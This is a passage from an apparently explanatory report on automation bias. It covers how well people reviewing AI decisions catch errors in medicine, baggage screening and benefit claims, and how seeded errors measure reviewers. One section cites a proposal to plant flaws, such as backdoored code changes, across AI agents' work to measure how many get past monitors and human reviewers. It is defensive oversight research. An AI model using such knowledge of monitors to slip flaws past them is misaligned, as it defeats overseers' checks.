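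The fall in accuracy from about 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so there is no measure of their accuracy without one, and the right suggestions probably raised accuracy above that level. The wrong suggestions also came with a different set of mammograms, which may have been harder to grade.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced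 readers. With 30 readings per group, the change among inexperienced readers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the false alarms could still have slightly influenced the very experienced readers.

A reviewer can also miss an error by never looking in the right place. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for a shorter time. Some of them probably never weighed the evidence against the AI, because they hadn't seen it. Better explanations of the AI's decision would do little to help them, because they needed to search the whole image.

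### Trained doctors and a chatbot

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan that bears on whether training in the weaknesses of AI protects reviewers. All 44 participants were physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them received the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

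In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given sound AI recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones. Scores for reasoning quality were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 18.3 percentage points for putting the right diagnosis first and 14.0 for reasoning quality.

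The second group's averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only half of its recommendations were wrong. If its physicians did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound recommendations, they were right on about 62% of the other three, some 29 points below the first group. Even this estimate includes physicians who never read the faulty advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

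Everyone in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap between the two groups came from faulty advice misleading physicians. A physician who would have got 65% of these cases right alone might get 90% right with perfect advice and 62% with faulty advice, and most of that gap would come from the benefit of perfect advice rather than the harm of faulty advice. The trial does show that physicians can still make many errors after 20 hours of training, so a training certificate doesn't prove that a reviewer will catch mistakes.

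Doctors can also ignore good advice from a chatbot. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such studies, concludes that a clinician's benefit from AI can't be inferred from the model's accuracy. An agency that only trained its caseworkers to be more suspicious of AI might lead them to ignore good advice more often.

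### When outcomes contradict the AI

Reviewers might learn to distrust a faulty AI by watching how its decisions turn out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

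The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working drug:** share treated | 89% | 56% | No reason to differ |
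| **Working drug:** rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% | No reason to differ |
| **Useless drug:** rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' own choices helped to hide the AI's mistake, because they gave the drug to more of the patients labeled "highly sensitive". A physician who treated patients at the average rates in the first experiment would see about 19 of those 30 patients recover, but only about 14 of the others. The difference comes entirely from the treatment rates, but it appears to support the labels. To notice this, the physician would have to look only at treated patients and see that about 70% recovered in both groups.

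Physicians could easily miss that the drug was useless, because most of the patients they treated got better. The evidence against the drug was that most untreated patients recovered too. At the average rates, a physician left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, and about 18 of those 25 recovered. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people overrate a treatment when treatment and recovery are both common, because they often see the two together.

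It is unclear how much of this pattern is specific to AI, because people may trust labels whatever their source. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without explicitly presenting the labels as an AI's work, as the newer experiments did. No group of physicians worked without labels or with labels from a human colleague. The physicians' opinions of AI, measured in the first experiment, also made no detectable difference to how they treated patients.

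Vinas and colleagues consider whether the physicians were sensible to defer to the system. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and could reasonably assume that someone had tested the AI. That might excuse their early decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their final ratings, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes. A caseworker at a benefits agency usually sees far fewer outcomes, because a family whose claim was wrongly refused may never contact the agency again.

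### Overruling an AI that is usually right

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) used a real AI that made its own mistakes. In the mammography and Pakistan experiments, researchers planted the wrong advice, and in the drug experiments they invented the labels. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 images of the inside of the ear. Three months later they diagnosed the same images again, this time with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI got the main diagnosis, which had three possible answers, right on 95 images.

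| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% |

Each group improved a great deal but still did worse than the AI. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 31.7% of the time.

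The clinicians had some ability to tell when to overrule the AI. Its differing diagnosis was wrong only 4% of the time when they accepted it, but the published counts imply that it was wrong between 34% and 38% of the time when they rejected it, eight or nine times as often. That error rate was still too low for their overrides to help, because overriding improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

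The counts also allow rough estimates of the clinicians' catch rate and false override rate. The AI got five images wrong, and 13 clinicians read each one, making 65 readings with wrong advice. The clinicians ended with the right diagnosis in at least 33 of these, a catch rate of just over 50%. They departed from a right AI diagnosis in roughly 100 of the other 1,235 readings, a false override rate of about 8%. By the break-even formula, reviewers like these would improve on an AI that was wrong more than about 14% of the time, but this AI was wrong 5% of the time.

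The AI did not cause every change between the two sessions. Clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, but in 33 of those 46 readings the AI had also given the correct diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to ordinary inconsistency, since people who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice or memory, because everyone did the unaided session first.

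The professors' apparent weakness may also partly reflect how the images were labeled. The AI's training labels and the reference answers came from the same procedure, in which two experienced otologists examined each image and the researchers kept only the images on which the two agreed. The AI had therefore learned to label images as those two otologists would, while a professor from a different school of thought could be marked wrong for a defensible diagnosis. The procedure also removed the ambiguous images on which experience might have mattered most.

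### Whether experts do better

Experience clearly helped in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's advice was correct, but very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones when it was wrong. Experience also appeared to help in the aneurysm experiment.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In the study, 22 endoscopists judged videos with and without a real AI. The results below come from 1,034 pairs of judgements, one without the AI and one with it.

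| First judgement and AI's advice | What the endoscopist did | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement wrong, AI right | Switched to the right answer | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Judgement right, AI wrong | Switched to the wrong answer | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Both right | Switched to the wrong answer | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |
| Both wrong | Switched to the right answer | 4 of 60 (7%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

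Experts followed wrong advice about as often as non-experts did, but they accepted right advice less often. Experts' accuracy rose from 71% on their first judgements to 74% on their final ones, while non-experts' rose from 68% to 75%. The AI alone was right 85% of the time. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't explain why they had disregarded the AI, beyond a feeling that it was wrong.

These differences are small, and the expert group was tiny. Roser and colleagues report four experts, but their results include 282 expert judgements, about as many as six people would make at 48 videos each. The groups may also have been too similar for a fair test of expertise, because the non-experts had practised for 10 years on average and the experts for 15. The two groups' unaided accuracy was similar, which is another reason to choose reviewers by a scored test instead of by title.

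The wider literature is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more. Five studies found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and five found no clear relationship. Only two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

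Jackson and colleagues suggest that experts tend to trust AI less and so reject more of its advice, both right and wrong, which would explain most of these results. Whether that improves their decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an expert catches 50% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its right decisions, while a novice catches 30% and wrongly overrides 5%.

| | AI alone | Novice with AI | Expert with AI |
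|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 30% of cases | 70% | 75.5% | 78% |
| AI wrong in 5% of cases | 95% | 91.8% | 88% |

The expert is the better reviewer when the AI is weak, but the novice does less damage when it is strong, in which case nobody should review every case. The novice becomes the better reviewer once the AI's error rate falls below 20%. Two experiments with the same people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about expertise just because one used a better AI. For the same reason, the claim that experts resist AI advice more doesn't by itself count for or against them.

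In the ear study, junior residents rejected a fifth of the AI diagnoses that differed from their own, slightly more than senior residents did, but apparently lacked the knowledge to do it well. Only 17% of their rejections were right, compared with 42% for professors and 47% for senior residents. Someone assigning reviewers would want to know how often each person's overrides are right, and years of experience give only a rough idea of that.

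In both the ear study and the Barrett's study, AI-assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average in their 2024 meta-analysis and again in 2026, mostly with newer systems. The 2026 analysis doesn't settle whether expertise helps, and Jackson and colleagues' review counts results without pooling them, so the size of any average advantage for experts is still unknown.

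### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The experiments with planted errors made the AI wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice got it in half their cases. A high error rate is practical because it reduces the number of cases needed. To see how a reviewer handles 30 errors, a researcher needs 100 cases if the AI is wrong 30% of the time, but 1,500 if it is wrong 2%.

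The AI's error rate affects how well reviewers catch errors, as well as how large the experiment must be. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect has at least two causes.

One is a change in how much evidence a person demands. A reviewer needs stronger evidence to override an AI that makes fewer errors, as with the bank letter in the benefits example. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, a detail in the file justifies overriding it once that detail is about 2.3 times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the detail has to be more than 49 times as common. Most wrong decisions don't come with evidence that strong, so a reviewer who has learned how rarely the AI is wrong will accept many of them.

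A standard model from signal detection theory shows how large this effect could be. In this model, each file gives the reviewer an overall impression of how suspicious the AI's decision is. These impressions follow one bell curve for right decisions and another for wrong ones. The curves have the same spread, and their centres are two standard deviations apart. The reviewer's ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones is the same in every row below, and only the AI's error rate differs.

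| AI wrong in | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 84% | 16% |
| 30% of cases | 72% | 8% |
| 10% of cases | 46% | 2% |
| 2% of cases | 17% | 0.2% |

A reviewer who caught 72% of errors in an experiment might therefore catch only 17% at work, without becoming any less skilled or careful. Real reviewers probably adjust less than this, because they have to guess the error rate from experience. But an agency that relied on a catch rate from an experiment with frequent errors would still overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch.

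In the model, the fall in the catch rate gives the most correct decisions overall, but it is a mistake when a missed error is much worse than a needless override. If a missed error is 10 times as bad, the reviewer facing the 2% error rate should override on weaker evidence, which would catch 58% of errors with a false override rate of nearly 4%. A reviewer who only tries to be right as often as possible will not do this unless someone explains how much worse a missed error is.

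The other cause is that people stop searching sooner when they don't expect to find anything. Rules for weighing evidence can't fix this, because the reviewer never sees the evidence. The eye-tracking results for mammograms seem to be an example. When the AI leaves an image with a cancer unmarked, the radiologist has a reason to think cancer is unlikely and spends less time looking at the place where it is.

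Cancer can be far more common in an experiment than in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how radiologists react to frequent cancers and to AI support, using a set of mammograms in which half had cancer. In the large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, about a hundredth of the rate in the experiment.

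### Planted errors and real ones

A researcher can put a wrong suggestion on any case, including an easy one, but a real AI tends to fail on cases that people also find difficult. In the Barrett's study, endoscopists working without the AI were right in 73% of their judgements on videos that the AI got right, but in only 45% on videos it got wrong. Experiments that plant errors at random miss this overlap and may make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are.

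Other features of laboratory experiments tend to make reviewers perform worse than they would in practice. No patient suffers if a physician trusts a worthless label in an online task, so participants may not try very hard. The clinicians in the ear study had a minute for each image and took a median of three seconds. They also saw only a still image and had no patient history or chance to examine the ear again. In practice, reviewers can sometimes get more information. A caseworker who doubts a refusal can phone the claimant, which may help more than studying the AI's answer for longer.

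Participants also know they are being tested, which probably makes them more alert than they would be in ordinary work. The effects of low stakes, missing information and observation don't predictably cancel out. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the gap between experienced and inexperienced readers of the same mammograms, are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. Sánchez concludes that single or limited studies can't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

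Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI. Only one followed how people's decisions with the AI changed over time, and none looked at what happens when clinicians get feedback on their performance. Most participants had used the AI for an hour or two. A caseworker who has approved the same system's recommendations every day for six months, nearly all of them right, has had much more time to get out of the habit of checking them.

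## Experiments on making review work better

Most methods for improving review are meant to get the reviewer to examine the case itself, not just the AI's answer. They change what the reviewer sees, when the reviewer sees it, how often the reviewer encounters errors, or who else reviews the case. Nearly all take staff time, and some have helped less in experiments than their designers hoped.

### Answering before seeing the AI

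Independent first judgement, in which the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's, is meant to counter people's tendency to avoid mental effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people showed this preference across a large range of tasks. Having to enter an answer first prevents reviewers from skipping the work of reaching one, as they can when a plausible answer is already on the screen.

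Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to force people to think. Their 199 crowd workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, and in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient. In one design, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

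| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them more than three times as likely to answer correctly when the AI was wrong, although people still did much better with no AI at all. Across all the meals, it made no detectable difference to the share of right answers. The averages imply that people forced to think did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, against 72%), which roughly cancelled out the gain from catching more of the AI's errors. With an AI that erred less often, forcing people to think would probably have lowered the overall share of right answers.

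People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. On the meals the AI got wrong, that group's share of fully correct answers (both ingredient and replacement) rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient, so the evidence for this worry is rather weak.

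The main result pools all three designs, only one of which is independent first judgement. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested that design alone. The 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest doctors, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification first. The other half classified each sound, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but made its accuracy fall over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

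Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. Only 12.5% of participants reported the AI's decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system.

The 95% interval for that last difference, calculated from the published spreads, is roughly −2 to 27 percentage points. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

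Participants' first answers did not get worse as the AI failed. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every right first answer contradicted the AI, and everyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a right one. Participants' confidence in their first judgements had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

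The researchers also give several reasons for caution. The blocks always came in the same order, which may account for some of the decline. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, and it is unclear how much of the result comes from that mismatch. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Real faults may also be subtler than a fall to 0%, or may come and go.

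The two studies differ in so many ways that any explanation of their results is partly a guess, but a likely one is that the meals were easier to check. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had noticed the bread could see that it was missing from the list. Participants had no similar way to check the AI on heart sounds, and they rated their own skill at listening to hearts at only 3 out of 5. A doctor who is unsure and has heard that the AI is 96% accurate has a fairly good reason to accept its answer.

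Experts don't always defer to the AI. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI that judges teaching videos, with errors planted in some of its output. Experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, but only 17% of those revisions, or under 4% of the ratings, were misdirected. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's output first, so this low rate can't be attributed to having experts rate first.

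The rule can still help an agency even if reviewers give way to the AI. If the agency's software stores the reviewer's first answer, it can send every disagreement with the AI to a second caseworker, whatever the first caseworker finally decides. In the last heart-sound block, that would have picked out every case where the first answer was right. However, the reviewer has to do the whole job unaided. An agency that can't manage this for every claim could require first answers on a random tenth of them.

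### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation could help a reviewer notice that a plausible answer rests on a bad reason. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from deliberately biased models. About half, chosen at random, also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model's prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images plainly showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

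Clinicians were right 73% of the time without the AI. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero or more than half of the loss. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A bright patch over a bone shows which area the model relied on, but the clinician still has to work out that bone density is unrelated to pneumonia.

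*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes another test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added, though the gain from the explanation could easily be due to chance. These figures average over right and wrong predictions, so they don't show whether the explanations helped anyone catch an error. The review also includes an experiment with 118 people in which explanations that showed how the image would have to change to alter the AI's answer did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings don't show how often people caught the AI's errors, and more trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable.

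Displaying the AI's confidence takes less of the reviewer's time, since it can be read in a second, and it should direct effort to the doubtful cases. Buçinca and colleagues showed one group a message with the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure of a suggestion. This group did not do detectably better than the group that saw only the suggestion and its explanation. That is weak evidence, because it comes from one arm of one experiment with lay people. But displaying confidence can't help reviewers catch mistakes the AI is confident about, and the scores that Yorke studied would have marked many wrong labels as nearly certain. A related risk is that a figure goes out of date. In the heart-sound experiment, the 96% came from validation and was badly outdated by the second block.

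### Workload and second readers

Hurried reviewers can't check much, whatever the screen shows them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to settle borderline marks. The study consisted of design workshops and did not measure how many mistakes participants caught, so the approaches they preferred may not be effective.

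Reviewers can also miss more during long sessions. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport baggage screeners with a high workload got worse at detecting threats after ten minutes. In other tasks that involve watching for rare events, performance often drops within half an hour. Switching reviewers to different work is easy if there is other work to do, but the screeners were checking X-ray images, so the timing may be different for people reviewing benefit files.

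Extra time alone may not improve review. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to stop people missing rare targets. One made people wait before responding. Another used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, but they still didn't search more thoroughly.

The same list includes adding a second reader. One experiment found that this reduced misses of rare targets, but another didn't. Much depends on what happens when the two readers disagree. For example, suppose the AI gets 90% of 1,000 claims right. The reviewer from the start, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of right decisions, is joined by an equally skilled colleague whose mistakes are independent.

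| Rule | Errors caught | Errors created | Right after review | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60 | 45 | 91.5% | 1,000 |
| Two readers, either can override | 84 | 88 | 89.6% | 2,000 |
| Two readers, both must override | 36 | 2 | 93.4% | 2,000 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 65 | 7 | 95.8% | About 2,130 |

If either reader can override the AI, the agency pays twice as much and its decisions are less accurate than the AI's alone. Having a third reader adjudicate costs only slightly more and is far more accurate. At 10 per review, adjudication costs about 260 per additional correct decision, which is worth paying if a mistake costs 500. Real readers make some of the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

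### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in someone else's work, often another AI's, and points them out to the reviewer. It saves time if the reviewer can go straight to the suspicious claims. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. In its main scenario, the AI flags 80% of detectable payment errors, reviewers correct 80% of those, and 80% of flags are real errors.

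Under these assumptions, reviewers correct 64% of the detectable errors. If either the AI's detection rate or the reviewers' success rate drops to 60%, the share falls to 48%. In both cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors if staff review only flagged cases. If staff also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions reach it with the weaker AI and 24 with the weaker reviewers. Money spent on a better critic is therefore partly wasted if reviewers don't act on its flags properly.

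The simulation's rates are assumed, and the most doubtful is the share of flags that mark real errors. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. If the AI it checks gets 10% of 1,000 claims wrong, 80 of the 125 flags mark real errors (64%). If the AI gets 2% wrong, only 16 of the 65 flags do (25%), and caseworkers may start to dismiss them.

Tests of critics often don't count false alarms, which are criticisms of things that were fine. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers, ten per paper, and measured how many AI reviewers found. Different models caught surprisingly different errors, so pooling their comments finds more. But pooling also combines their false alarms, which the test didn't count, so an editor can't tell from the results how many comments they would have to read to find each real error.

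A critic can also miss errors because it doesn't check for them. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts that contained either no mistake or one wrong financial figure, such as a number with two digits swapped. It could look up lines in the companies' statements. With one look-up it caught a third of the wrong figures, and with nine it caught them all. When the researcher told it the true error rate, it checked more when the rate was higher. Looking everything up is an easy fix when every figure has a source to compare it with, but many of a caseworker's judgements have no such source.

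The reviewer also has to notice when the critic is wrong. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in the AI judge's output and with 10% of its correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the judge reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was. By the break-even formula, most disagreements at those rates would be right only if the judge erred more than about 19% of the time.

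### Seeded errors and airport baggage

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed among real ones to measure whether reviewers catch it. Unlike with an audit, the agency learns immediately when a reviewer misses one. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussing a similar method in 1964 for people who watched radar screens or inspected factory goods.

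Airports have made the most use of threat image projection, in which software puts fake threats into X-ray images of luggage and records each screener's responses. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that US aviation officials were introducing the software. In a typical system, 1% to 4% of bags get a fictional gun, knife or bomb. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it.

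That second inspection matters outside airports too. An agency that puts a false refusal into a caseworker's queue must withdraw it before anyone acts on it, even if the caseworker approves the refusal.

An agency can plant errors throughout an AI's decisions, including those never sent to a reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that under 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It therefore proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, across all of the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If a benefits agency's referral rule sends 40% of planted errors to caseworkers, and they catch 75% of those, the agency catches 30% overall. Planting errors only among referred claims would measure the caseworkers' 75% but would not count the errors the rule failed to refer.

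### How many seeds an agency needs

Suppose a caseworker catches 45 of 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 75%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because a different 60 would have given a different count. With $\hat p = 0.75$, $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

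which gives about 63% to 84%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of seeds grows.

| Seeded errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 45 of 60 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| 450 of 600 | 75% | 71% to 78% |

Sixty seeds can show that a caseworker is neither approving everything nor catching nearly everything, but they are too few to rank caseworkers. A colleague who catches 51 of 60 looks ten percentage points better, though a gap of that size could easily be luck. If seeds make up 3% of the queue and a caseworker handles 40 claims a day, reviewing 60 seeds takes that caseworker 50 working days. Ten caseworkers would review 600 in the same time, so the agency can know its team's average fairly well long before it knows much about any one person.

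Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, worked out how many seeds it takes to tell people apart, using 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences and not chance. If one set of seeds has reliability $r$, a set $k$ times as large has reliability

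$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

In the first half-year, 93 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first impression. By the formula, 60 seeds would have given about 0.6. Buser and colleagues treat 0.8 as the minimum when a score has consequences for someone's job, and reaching it required 159 seeds per screener. In the last half-year it required 324, because most screeners were catching nearly all the seeds and their scores hardly differed.

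The usual baggage screening system records only whether screeners catch or miss fakes, so it measures their catch rate but not their false override rate. An agency should therefore also include correct AI decisions that resemble the planted errors, and count how often reviewers override them. As a cruder warning sign, Ghanem (2026) suggests in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that someone who never overrides an AI known to make errors isn't reviewing its decisions.

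### Seeds as practice

Seeds also make errors less rare, which may keep reviewers searching. Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who looked for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T and ended with feedback. False alarms stayed under 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

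Seeding mainly helped people find targets that resembled the seeds. When people searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra trials, and eye tracking showed that they had learned to look towards its features, not to inspect more of the display. If an agency seeds only errors about savings, its caseworkers may get better at spotting those but not at spotting a wrong household size. Seeding also takes time. In the first experiment, which had one extra trial for every five ordinary ones, students took about 8% longer to decide that no target was present.

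Benefit claims are more ambiguous than letters, so more suspicion may also mean more false overrides. Suppose the AI errs on 2% of claims and seeded errors raise the share of errors in the queue to 5%. By a rough estimate from the earlier signal-detection model, a reviewer who fully adjusts to the higher rate will catch 32% of real errors instead of 17%, but the false override rate will rise from 0.2% to 0.7%. Over 1,000 real claims, the reviewer would catch about three more errors and create about five more, so seeding is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 1.7 times as harmful as a needless override.

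Seeds also train reviewers, probably better than a course about AI's weaknesses, such as the 20 hours that the physicians in Pakistan completed. Airports combine seeds with training software that gets harder as the screener improves, and Schwaninger and Wales report better performance after a year of it. But scores can rise for other reasons. Buser and colleagues found that scores rose over four years, but couldn't tell how much of the rise came from training, experience, better recruitment or screeners recognising old fakes.

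### When the seeds are too easy

When planted test cases are easy to spot, reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with fake threats. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags, so much of the problem came from where the software placed the threats.

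Airports can compare how screeners do on seeded fakes with how they do in covert tests, in which someone carries a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues made this comparison using 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who caught more fakes also caught more real items. A screener one standard deviation above average on the fakes had about an 85% chance of catching the item in a covert test, compared with 79% on average. But screeners caught a higher share of the fakes than of the real items. Airports can therefore use seeded fakes to tell which screeners are better or whether a team is improving, but the catch rate on fakes can overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

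Good seeds are hard to make. AI models caught nearly all of the first set in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, which got harder errors only by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion was the sentence that explained how a paper calculated its main measure. An agency could likewise remove a bank statement from a file and leave the AI's confident refusal in place. It should also retire seeds that nearly everyone catches, as Buser and colleagues advise airports to do when average catch rates approach 90%.

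Realistic seeds can still mislead if they are in the wrong places. Ghanem writes the chance that an error gets through as

$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \operatorname{Cov}(b,t),$$

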